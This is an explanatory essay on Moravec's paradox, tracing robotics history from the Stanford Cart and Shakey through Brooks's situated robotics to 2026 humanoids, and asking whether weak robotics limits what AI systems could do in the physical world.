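# Moravec's paradox and whether weak robotics limits the power of AI

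## What Moravec's paradox says and why it bears on AI power

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, were easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people find easy, were hard for computers. It is named after Hans Moravec, a computer scientist who worked on robots at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon. He and several other AI researchers described it in the 1980s.

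An extreme case of the contrast came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge chose the line of attack, and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did much of the technical work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, Lean's developers and users certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately ran all 175,187 files through Lean and the main theorems through a second, independently written checker, and found no errors.

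In the same weeks, DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reported that the French startup Gobano Robotics ran a robot for 18 hours in an industrial laundry, where it picked white towels from a heap and folded them. By the company's count, it succeeded 99.5% of the time, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Weave Robotics sells a legless home robot, Isaac 1, that folds laundry and does basic chores for $7,999, according to Ulanoff (2026), in *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry*. A San Francisco company described by Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, is building a house-cleaning service around human-shaped robots. But DeGeurin places the home models firmly in the early-adopter phase, and no robot on sale can be relied on to do a household's laundry. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in The Conversation's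 *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot system of any kind yet handles the whole job reliably, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them.

In 2026, the remaining difficulty for robots is handling objects in places that nobody has tidied for them, rather than movement itself. Fung points out that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 humanoid games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But a running track is predictable, whereas a shirt may be inside out or have one sleeve trapped under a towel, and the rest of the cloth moves when a robot lifts one corner.

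The sensorimotor gap is the difference between what AI systems can work out and what they can reliably perceive and do with a machine body. If a highly capable AI cannot act on the material world, its power may have a limit that more thinking cannot raise. But if it can get the same results by means other than robots, the clumsiness of robots is a poor guide to what it could do.

### The original statements

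Moravec's best-known statement of the paradox comes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec (1991) recounts the history behind that sentence in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965, computer programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) connected cameras and robot arms to their computers so that programs could gather information directly from the world. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed.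 Moravec's explanation, which some critics dispute, is that evolution has had far longer to perfect seeing and moving than abstract thought.

In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert set out to build one of those block-handling machines, using a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer. Minsky (1986) recalls in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, that getting the robot to build with children's blocks took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs found the edges of the blocks in the camera image. These were unreliable, so the team wrote others that used touch sensors in the fingertips to confirm that a block was where it appeared to be. Even keeping the robot from taking blocks out of the tower it was building turned out to be a problem, though that rule seems too obvious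 to state. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems were more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults find hard, and that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

That remark is about people as much as machines. Minsky continued that we notice simple mental processes that go wrong more than complex ones that run smoothly, so our offhand judgments about which of our abilities are simple are unreliable. This explains why early researchers expected vision to be easy once they had solved algebra. It is also a reason not to assume that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could sort socks.

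The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version of Moravec's paradox in *The Language Instinct* (1994). Looking back over three and a half decades of work on AI, he concluded above all that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

### The Stanford Cart

Moravec had seen this daily for most of the 1970s while working with the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera. According to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), engineers at Stanford built the Cart in the early 1960s under a NASA contract to study how people on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon. Moravec wrote a program to drive it through a cluttered room without human control, using only the camera's pictures.

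*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes one cycle of the Cart's operation. The camera slid along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. One routine picked out about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, and another searched for the same patches in the other eight. Near objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the program could work out how far away each patch was from the size of its shift. It then plotted a path well clear of everything it had located, drove the Cart a little under a metre along it, and stopped to take nine more pictures.

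Each cycle lasted ten to fifteen minutes. A 20-metre course with two or three large obstacles took about five hours, which was also as long as the battery could power the video system. About two-thirds of each cycle went on finding out where things were, with roughly five minutes spent capturing usable images and five finding and matching the patches. Updating the map, planning the route and drawing a record of both, which might be called thinking, took about another five minutes.

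Two long indoor runs went almost perfectly, though the battery ran down before the end of one. The outdoor run went less well because the program was so slow that shadows shifted by up to half a metre between moves, and their sharp edges were the kind of feature it tended to track. Its estimate of the Cart's position drifted until it had mapped the same obstacles twice, in different places. After a restart, the Cart drove into a large cardboard shape, and Moravec had to move the shape out of the way by hand. Roboticists call this an intervention, and how often a robot needs one is still one of the most informative facts about it. The program detected every chair but missed plain white cardboard objects about half the time, because their blank surfaces had no features for it to match.

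### Sensors, actuators and the loop between them

Any robot needs sensors, such as cameras or touch sensors, and actuators, which turn signals into physical action. Motors and valves are the usual examples of actuators, but a person who follows instructions also fits the definition. The robot's policy is the program or trained model that maps what it senses to what it does next. Moravec wrote the Cart's policy by hand, using geometry. Most recent progress has come from policies that a computer learns from examples.

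Engineers also distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control. In an open loop, the machine carries out its commands without checking their effect. In a closed loop, it acts, checks the result and corrects. The Cart used both. During each short move it ran open loop, because the program could switch the motors on and off but could not measure how far the wheels had turned. It relied on a simulation of the Cart that was accurate to about 20% in good conditions, and less accurate when the slope of the ground or the charge in the battery changed. The loop closed only when the Cart stopped and new pictures showed where it had gone.

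How quickly a robot must sense and correct its movements depends on the task. It can work slowly around a chair, which stays still, but cloth can slip out of a gripper in an instant. A person folding a shirt feels the slip and tightens their grip without thinking. A robot needs much less correction where people can arrange for every part to arrive in the same place, which is why factories adopted robots first. The few profitable uses Moravec could list in 1991 included spot welding and spray painting cars.

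Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps show where robots are still weak. NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, has tendon-driven hands that can sense touch and control how hard they press. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges the hardware impressive but still short of the reliable autonomy that everyday chores demand. DeGeurin notes that when NEO attempts laundry, a person in a virtual-reality headset may be controlling it. The operator replaces the software that decides how the robot moves, but the motors and fingers stay the same. The use of teleoperation therefore suggests that much of the sensorimotor gap now lies in the software, although it does not prove that the hands are good enough.

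### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of Moravec's paradox tend to mix up three claims, even though a person can accept any one of them and reject the others. The difficulty claim is that sensorimotor skill is harder to automate than reasoning. The embodiment claim is that real intelligence needs a body. The power claim is that an AI without good robots cannot gain much power over the world.

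Strictly speaking, Moravec's paradox is only the difficulty claim, which is about how much work it takes to build a skill into a machine. The Cart, the block-builder and the laundry basket are all evidence for that claim.

The embodiment claim is about the nature of intelligence, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme around a version of it. Moravec came close to it in a 1983 paper, where he argued, by analogy with animal evolution, that solving the control and perception problems of a mobile robot step by step was among the best ways to reach general AI. This is weaker than claiming that there is no other way. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the stronger claim, because the system that helped to find it has no body. Anyone who still holds that real intelligence requires a body now has to explain which part of intelligence the proof did not need.

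The power claim is about physical leverage, the ability to bring about chosen changes in the material world by any means. The means could be a robot, an existing machine with a network connection, or a person.

Chess shows how the difficulty claim can be true while the power claim is false. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the top hundred players in the world, provided that someone typed in the moves. Moravec observed that robotics at the time could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces. This wide sensorimotor gap need not have made the computers lose any games, because a person could serve as the actuator, making the computer's moves on the board and typing in the opponent's replies. The computer's choices then determined where its pieces stood, and the typed replies closed the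 loop by giving it each new position.

Chess is an easy case because a piece weighs almost nothing, the helper is willing, and nobody has a reason to interfere. Building a factory takes thousands of people who can refuse, make mistakes, ask for more money or wonder what the factory is for. So the chess computers show that the power claim does not follow from the difficulty claim, but they do not show that the power claim is false at the scale that matters. Evidence on that question has to come from something other than the failings of robots.

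In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) wrote that even if computers soon automated most work with information, they would leave a larger number of essential physical tasks untouched, and construction, repair, cleaning and transport would "remain in human hands". This can be read to mean that AI would depend on people, because an AI that cannot repair the building its computers sit in needs people who will. It can also be read to mean that AI would have a supply of labour, because these workers exist and most of them already take instructions for pay.

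People who accept the difficulty claim respond to the power claim in three main ways. Some agree with it and see the physical world as a lasting constraint, because intelligence can do little to shorten the time it takes to build, repair and experiment. Others hold that an AI needs no body, since it could command, persuade or pay people to act for it. Still others expect robotics to catch up, because a sufficiently capable AI will design and build the robots it lacks.

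Moravec also expected the gap to close, though he thought faster computers would close it. In 1991 he predicted that general-purpose robots would be cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals between 2000 and 2010. They would gain powerful reasoning programs only in the 2030s, and later generations could replace people in every essential task. Powerful reasoning programs came a few years earlier than he predicted, but the robot that can clean a bathroom is more than fifteen years late. Because reasoning came first, the reverse of the order he expected, the claim that weak robotics limits AI's power is worth testing.

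## The situated robotics view: intelligence comes from acting in the world

In the mid-1980s a group of researchers, several of them at MIT, decided that the way robots like the Stanford Cart used information was a worse problem than their slow computers. The Cart planned from a model of the room and then moved without looking, so it always acted on old information. A faster computer would only have shortened the delay. The researchers developed an alternative, called situated or behaviour-based robotics, which builds intelligence from constant interaction with the world, with little or no internal planning. Rodney Brooks, who led MIT's mobile robot group, went furthest and argued that human-level intelligence would also have to develop from such interaction.

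### Shakey and the trouble with plans

Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, was the classic robot of the older kind. It had wheels, a television camera and a range finder, and it pushed boxes around a few tidy rooms. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s still favoured a design with three systems that ran in sequence. A sensing system turned camera or sonar data into a model of the world, a planning system used the model to work out a list of actions, and an execution system carried them out.

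Shakey's planner, STRIPS, represented the world as a list of logical statements. It described each action by its preconditions (the statements that had to be true beforehand), the statements the action deleted from the list and the statements it added. It planned by searching for a sequence of actions that would turn the current list into one containing the goal.

Stacking toy blocks is a simple example. Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is ON(A,B), meaning A is on top of B. The model then contains ON(C,A), ON(A,TABLE), ON(B,TABLE), CLEAR(B) and CLEAR(C), where a clear block has nothing on it. The action PUT-ON(A,B) has the preconditions CLEAR(A) and CLEAR(B). CLEAR(A) is missing, so the planner searches for an action that would add it and finds PUT-ON(C,TABLE). The finished plan is to put C on the table, then put A on B.

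Suppose that someone moves C from A to B just after the camera takes its picture. If the robot carries out the plan without looking again, its gripper closes on empty air above A, and it wrongly updates its model to show C on the table. In the second step, it picks up A, carries it to B and pushes it into C, because the model shows that space as free. Checking the second step's preconditions first would prevent the collision, because B is no longer clear. Shakey's builders added a program that made such checks and could skip steps that had become unnecessary. But when no remaining step fits the situation, the robot has to stop and plan again, and someone may move another block while it does so.

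Two older puzzles from logic underlie this failure. The first is the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. Moving C does not change the colour of A or the position of the door, but a purely logical system cannot assume this unless a statement covers it. With 100 facts and 20 kinds of action, that could take 2,000 statements, nearly all of them recording no change. STRIPS avoided the list by assuming that any fact an action did not delete stayed true. This works well as long as only the robot moves the blocks.

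The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions for an action. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. The action PUT-ON(A,B) likewise assumes that A is not glued to the table.

In *What are plans for?* (1988), Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at MIT's AI laboratory, added that a robot should sometimes drop a plan because of good luck. If you are walking to the kitchen to fetch a pen, a precondition might cover a closed kitchen door, but no list of preconditions includes a pen on a desk outside the door. They also asked how the robot can tell which object is A. That is easy if every block carries a bar code, but suitcases at an airport and cars in a car park take work to tell apart, and the planner's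 notation assumes that this work is already done. Chapman had also proved that this type of planning has severe computational limits, which quickly get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic.

This view still allows for plans in places that people have arranged for them. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepted that a robot could follow a program blindly when the task was simple and engineers had carefully prepared the surroundings, but she objected to doing so anywhere else.

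### Avoid, wander, explore

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot control system built in layers, each with its own route from sensors to motors. The first layer was a complete system that let the robot do one simple thing. Brooks debugged it and never changed it again, then added a second layer that could do more, and a third on top of that. He named the design the subsumption architecture because the higher layers take over, or subsume, the roles of the lower ones. In the older design, each part does one job for the whole robot, such as seeing or planning, so the robot can do nothing until every part works.

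Each layer consists of small modules that send one another short messages along fixed connections. The modules share no memory and have no central controller. A higher layer can inhibit a lower module's output, which blocks its messages for a set time, or suppress the module's input, which replaces the usual messages with the higher layer's own. When the higher layer stops sending, the lower layer's messages get through again, so if a higher layer fails, the robot keeps running with simpler behaviour.

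The first robot with this design, Allen, was about 43 centimetres across and carried a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. Its lowest layer only avoided things. One module treated every echo as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and added the forces up:

F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance to the i-th obstacle and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it, so an obstacle half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away. When the total push grew large enough, another module turned the robot and drove it in the direction of the push. A separate module stopped the robot if anything was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until someone approached, and two people walking together could herd it through a doorway.

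The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, one module generated a random heading. Another added that heading to the repulsive force from the layer below and sent the combined direction to the motors, suppressing the lower layer's own command. Allen now crossed the room, steering around obstacles, and the first layer's emergency stop still worked as before.

The third layer made Allen explore. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, a module blocked the wandering and started a search for a long stretch of free space. The layer then sent headings towards the far end of that space instead of random ones, and used the turning of the wheels to estimate how far the robot had gone. If a person stepped in front of Allen, the lower layers steered it off course and the third layer corrected the heading afterwards. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, and Allen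 came to rest where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall. After a few idle seconds the search began again and usually produced a different goal, so the robot recovered even though Brooks had written no rule about walls or getting stuck.

Allen spent several hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, moving or still, although Brooks noted that the people had been careful to move slowly. This was a clear advance on the Cart, but the layers were not the only reason. Allen's sonar sensors measured distance directly, whereas the Cart had to calculate it from photographs. Brooks had meant Allen to explore by camera too, but the vision program was not ready, so it used a sonar routine instead. Most of the computing also happened on a larger machine linked to the robot by radio.

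Brooks's 1986 paper was less radical than its reputation. Allen's three layers were the lowest of eight levels, and the higher ones included building maps, reasoning about identifiable objects, and planning changes to the world. Brooks described map-making as crucial for a useful robot.

### The world as its own best model

Four years later, Brooks took a harder position in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He set out the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and actuators. In his experience, once a designer accepts this, the need for traditional symbolic representations soon disappears. A robot does not need a stored description of the room, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete, so the robot only has to sense the right parts of it often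 enough.

The robot Herbert was the best demonstration. Jonathan Connell, one of Brooks's students, programmed it to wander through the laboratory's offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. It had 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser system that measured the shapes in front of it once a second, and an arm controlled by 15 separate behaviours. None of the modules that generated behaviour sent messages to any other.

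Herbert's modules coordinated through the robot's surroundings. When the laser system found something shaped like a can, it drove the robot until the arm was in line with the can, and did nothing more. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. Local sensors guided the hand until its fingers were on either side of the can. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the closed hand made the arm pull back. If a person put a can between the fingers, the robot skipped the earlier steps and carried on from there, whereas the blocks-world plan goes wrong as soon as anyone interferes. Herbert showed that the method could work, but Brooks did not report how often it succeeded.

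Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, walked over rough ground without any central model of where its legs were. Successive control layers let it stand, walk without sensing, adjust to the ground using force measurements, and follow a warm body such as a person. Squirt, a 50-gram robot with a 1,300-byte program, hid in dark corners and came out towards noises once they had stopped.

Brooks supported the hypothesis with an evolutionary argument much like Moravec's. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and mammals about 250 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge must be fairly simple to add once a creature can move and stay alive. He also noted the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention, so AI could start with them and skip the slow early stages. He replied that the robots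 built on symbols performed worse than his. That was fair evidence about robots in 1990, but it did not settle what a system that never had to move might learn.

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that nobody yet understood human-level intelligence well enough to divide it into the right pieces (quoted in Jordanous, 2020). Researchers should therefore build whole creatures, however simple, and let them operate in the real world. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, published the same year, he added that the design of ordinary computers had misled researchers by giving them a picture of thought that had little to do with how animals work.

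Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory, followed walls and corridors and set aside a small group of linked modules for each landmark it came across, with further links between neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to a particular place, activity spread from that place through the links and guided the robot there. Brooks presented Toto as proof that his approach could handle maps without a central data structure. But Toto still had a map, since it stored facts about places that its sensors could not currently detect. So although the slogans suggested that a robot might need no representation, the real dispute by 1990 was over what kind it needed.

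### Pengi, the photocopier and what plans are for

Agre and Chapman (1987) made a similar case in *Pengi* with a program that played the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees hunt it, and either side can kill the other by kicking a cube into it. The program played without plans or an explicit model of the board.

Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, describes a position in Pengi's game in which no ice cube lines up with the bee. The penguin kicks one cube so that it slides until it hits another and stops in line with the bee. The penguin then walks round behind the first cube and kicks it again. A conventional planner would write out four steps and follow them. Pengi makes the first kick because a visual check shows a clear path and a second cube placed to stop the first. It makes the second kick because a cube is now lined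 up with a bee, and it would do the same if the cube had got there by accident. When the bee flies off or a better chance comes up, Pengi does something else.

This depended on Pengi's use of labels such as "the bee I am attacking", which could refer to one bee now and a different one a moment later. A conventional program would instead give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and track them all. Agre called Pengi's approach deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here". It let one rule about the bee under attack cover every bee in the game. The part of Pengi that chose its moves had no memory, and the vision system stored only a few markers on the screen.

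Pengi played slightly better than Agre did and won from time to time. Chapman, who wrote the program and was an expert player, used tactics that he and Agre could not yet describe well enough to build into it. Pengi could also see the whole board, an advantage few robots have. Agre accepted that a harder game might sometimes force the program to consult a plan.

Matthew Ginsberg objected that a program which looks up the right action for every situation would have to be impossibly large, and gave the example of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) answered with Blockhead, a program that copied a stack of blocks in a scene of 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. A circuit of 152 logic gates made its decisions. Blockhead moved a few visual markers around the scene: one on the block to copy next, another on a loose block with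 the same letter, and a third on top of any pile covering that loose block. It cleared the pile, moved the block and went on to the next letter. It did not need to record the other blocks, so the number of possible arrangements did not affect the size of the circuit.

Blockhead's weakness was its vision system. Chapman acknowledged that it read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation, and so skipped problems such as separating one object from another in a noisy image. On a real table, solving those problems would have been most of the work. Blockhead shows that a program with good perception can act sensibly without a full model, but robots lacked good perception.

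The most influential criticism of plans came from outside robotics. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. She filmed pairs of beginners doing copying jobs, and compared everything they said and did with the small part that the machine could detect, such as a button press or an opened cover. The help system inferred from those signals which step of a standard plan the users had reached, and displayed the next instruction. This worked as long as the users followed the plan. When they misread an instruction, the machine could not detect the puzzled conversation from which any human helper would have learned what had gone wrong.

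A paper jam is one example of the mismatch. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, a profile of Suchman, describes a copier that instructs its user to reload every page in the original order, although the user understands that only the last page needs copying again. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, the research report behind her 1987 book of the same name, argued that no designer can fix in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation where someone uses it. The book, as quoted in Svein's (2023) lecture notes *Planer og situert handling*, compares a plan to a map, which a traveller may rely on but which does not control the traveller's movements.

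Suchman held that plans are useful, but that people use them as one resource among several and work out what to do as they go. Agre and Chapman took up this idea and proposed that computer scientists treat a plan more like directions given to a friend, instead of as a program. Chapman concluded that because people can be relied on to act sensibly, a plan for them can be far simpler than the activity it describes and need only cover the points where the right action is unclear.

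This conclusion partly supports the power claim and partly weakens it. An AI that runs a simple machine has to specify almost everything, and will face all the problems of the blocks-world plan. An AI that instructs people can leave out most of the detail, because they will deal with the stuck door and the missing part themselves. But the copier shows that instructions can go wrong when their source detects too little of what its helpers are doing. This also applies to firms, armies and states, whose planners cannot fully see the conditions they plan for.

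### Replies from the other side

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, David Kirsh (1991), a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided that a creature's senses pick out the right features of its surroundings. But he denied that situated robotics could be extended all the way to human abilities. He argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do, and that representation is useful in perception, learning and control.

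Herbert could take a soda can because everything it needed to sense was in front of it. But suppose it should leave the cans in one office until Friday, because their owner is collecting them for an art project. The robot would have to remember a fact about a person for several days and apply it to cans it has never seen. Better sensors would not help, because nothing about the cans reveals that they should be left there.

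Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disputed the situated robotics programme's insistence on physical bodies. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepted that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Operating systems and databases are also real environments. People use and change them, and a program working in them can act, check the result and try again. Experiments are inexpensive and aren't delayed by hardware faults. Etzioni considered many of the problems of building physical robots difficult but peripheral to the study of intelligence.

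*New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks's survey for the journal *Science*, had already separated being situated from being embodied. An airline reservation system is situated, because it responds to a constantly changing database, but it has no body. An industrial paint-spraying robot has a body but is not situated, because it cannot detect the shape of what it paints. Etzioni was in effect proposing AI that is situated but not embodied. Events since then have favoured him. The systems that now do mathematics and write software get plenty of feedback, almost none of it through a body. Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, is one environment that supplies such feedback, because it accepts or rejects every step that a program submits.

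In the early 1990s several groups of roboticists independently arrived at a compromise that Gat calls the three-layer architecture. The bottom layer links sensors tightly to motors and keeps little or no memory, much like Allen's lower layers. The middle layer selects which of these behaviours to run and in what order, and stores a record of what has happened so far. The top layer does slow work, such as planning a route, in the background so that the robot never has to stop and wait. Its plans guide the middle layer but don't specify every movement.

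Chapman wrote in 1989 that planning took so much computation, and reactive systems were so short-sighted, that even a combination of the two would be useless. He was wrong, and three-layer designs that combined them became a standard way to build mobile robots. Connell, who had programmed Herbert, later built one with a symbolic layer on top of a subsumption layer.

### The Roomba's two lives

Brooks's best-known robots are vacuum cleaners. He co-founded iRobot in 1990, and in 2002 it began selling the Roomba for about $200. The first models had no map. They spiralled outwards, followed walls, and backed away from whatever they bumped into before setting off in a new direction. They cleaned most of a floor by going over it many times. The programming was similar in approach to Allen's, and it worked in millions of homes that no engineer had seen. Tight feedback and simple behaviours had produced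 a cheap, robust robot for untidy places, which researchers in the sense-plan-act tradition had not managed to build in more than thirty years.

iRobot later brought maps back with the Roomba 980, released in 2015, which used a camera to map the home and track its own position. The map let the robot clean in straight rows and, after recharging, return to where it had stopped. A robot without a map cannot tell which rooms it has already cleaned, because it can sense only the part of the world nearby. This limits how well the world can serve as its own best model.

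The Roomba's history matches that of situated robotics as a whole. The field's account of skilled movement has held up, because a machine that handles real objects has to sense and correct continually, and no advance plan can replace that. Its proposal to largely avoid representation has not, since even a vacuum cleaner works better with a map. Its strongest claim, that intelligence has to grow out of a body acting in the world, has held up least well. An early statement of that claim by Agre and Chapman, reproduced on Chapman's website *Meaningness*, describes abstract reasoning as "emergent from, or parasitic upon, concrete activity". That may still be true of children, but the Riemann proof counts against it as a general rule.

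Brooks can therefore be right that robots will gain physical skill slowly, as he still expects in essays from 2025 and 2026, even though systems without bodies reason well. His early work still bears on whether weak robotics limits AI's power, because it implies that something close to the action has to do the sensing and correcting. In his robot Allen, a ring of sonars and a few simple modules did this, and in Suchman's photocopier study, the person standing in front of the machine did.

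## The view that the physical world will hold AI back for decades

Brooks has sold robots as well as studied them. Rethink Robotics, which he founded in 2008, delivered thousands of robots with arms but no legs to factories, and his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He knows better than most people how robots perform outside demonstrations. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, because investors have asked him why he builds robots with wheels when humanoids are about to take over most human jobs. He thinks it is a fantasy to expect this within decades, and his first reason concerns the human hand.

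### The missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, but she keeps failing to pick up a match, then fumbles with it, and the task takes four times as long.

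The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure, and others to stretched skin or the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. A camera records none of this, so a hand squeezing a ripe tomato can look just like one squeezing a stone, although the forces are very different.

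Yet in 2025 Tesla and the startup Figure announced that they would train their humanoids on video of people doing ordinary tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts. Brooks thinks this collects the wrong data. In other projects, people operate the robot remotely, but they feel little or nothing of what it touches.

Large amounts of data have already transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but Brooks argues that each of these successes relied on older technology for capturing the right signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and speech programs still divide a recording into short frames and frequency bands before any learning starts. People had been storing language in writing for thousands of years. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play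 it back.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Most projects train a policy that chooses the robot's next action directly from its current sensor readings. He suspects that people instead follow a plan for the task and use touch to adjust it as they go. This is a surprising suggestion from him because he designed Allen, a robot that reacted to its sensors without following a plan.

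The argument about touch is a strong objection to training on video alone, but it is weaker as a forecast. Brooks admits that language models became fluent without any of the experience of the world that he and most other researchers had expected them to need, so a machine may not need a sense that people depend on. In replies to readers, he narrows his claim to ordinary cameras and says he has no objection to adding other sensors. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT already collects richer data with a touch-sensitive robot hand attached to a glove. The hand copies the movements of the wearer's fingers, and the wearer feels some of the resistance at its joints.

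Robots have nothing like the internet's supply of text to learn from. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), Brooks points out that language models learned from writing that already existed, whereas robot companies have to pay people to produce their data one task at a time.

Results since then partly support both sides. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, then a colleague of Brooks, published 15 challenges for humanoid robots. Most, such as peeling an orange, are easy for an eight-year-old. According to the technology newsletter Understanding AI (2026), the startup Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the 15 within three and a half months, much sooner than Holson had expected. But its robot succeeded only 52% of the time, and on almost all the tasks it took four to ten times as long as a person.

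### Newman's list

In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, lists the obstacles that a general-purpose robot would have to overcome. He suggests checking demonstration videos against the list, since a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid the robot's weaknesses.

The first obstacle is that no robot hand combines human levels of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways in which the joints can bend), compared with about two dozen in a human hand. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip, but these tiny sensors do not survive heavy use. Factories still mostly use the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that open and close together, which dates from the mid-1960s.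 Brooks notes that one German manufacturer, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties of this gripper, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

Perception is the next problem. A robot has to pick out one object in a crowded cupboard, see where to grasp it, and avoid knocking over the things in front of it. Then it has to plan how to get a screwdriver into a half-closed machine, for example, and change the plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. It also needs context. A robot in a nursing home has to know whether a resident always walks with a limp or is about to fall.

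Errors in any of these areas add up over a long job. If a robot completes each step correctly 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Strength, energy and durability are harder to achieve in a robot with legs, because the legs must move the weight of its motors, battery and computer. Newman notes that wheels make all three problems easier but cannot climb stairs or step over clutter. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that the Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, works for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool, although Unitree builds its robots to be cheap and other makers' robots may do better.

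Some faults appear only after months of use. Agility Robotics found that a few of its robots fell over whenever they crouched, but stood normally once helped up. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly with every step, until crouching pulled a cable loose. Understanding AI reports that the fault showed up only after thousands of steps. Better reasoning might have found the cause sooner, but someone still had to run the robots long enough for the fault to appear.

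Newman's list is not a forecast that the physical world will hold AI back for decades. According to an earlier post on Second Thoughts, capable robots would follow "within a few years at most" once AI could do most knowledge work.

### Why a bigger robot is a more dangerous one

Most humanoids keep their balance with stiff joints and powerful motors, which add energy to the legs whenever the robot starts to tip. If the correction fails, that energy swings the robot's metal limbs. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it is walking.

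Humanoid robots become more dangerous as they get larger, even if small ones seem safe to stand beside. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, so moving its limbs at a given speed takes eight times the energy. If it falls, it lands with 16 times the energy, because eight times the mass drops from twice the height.

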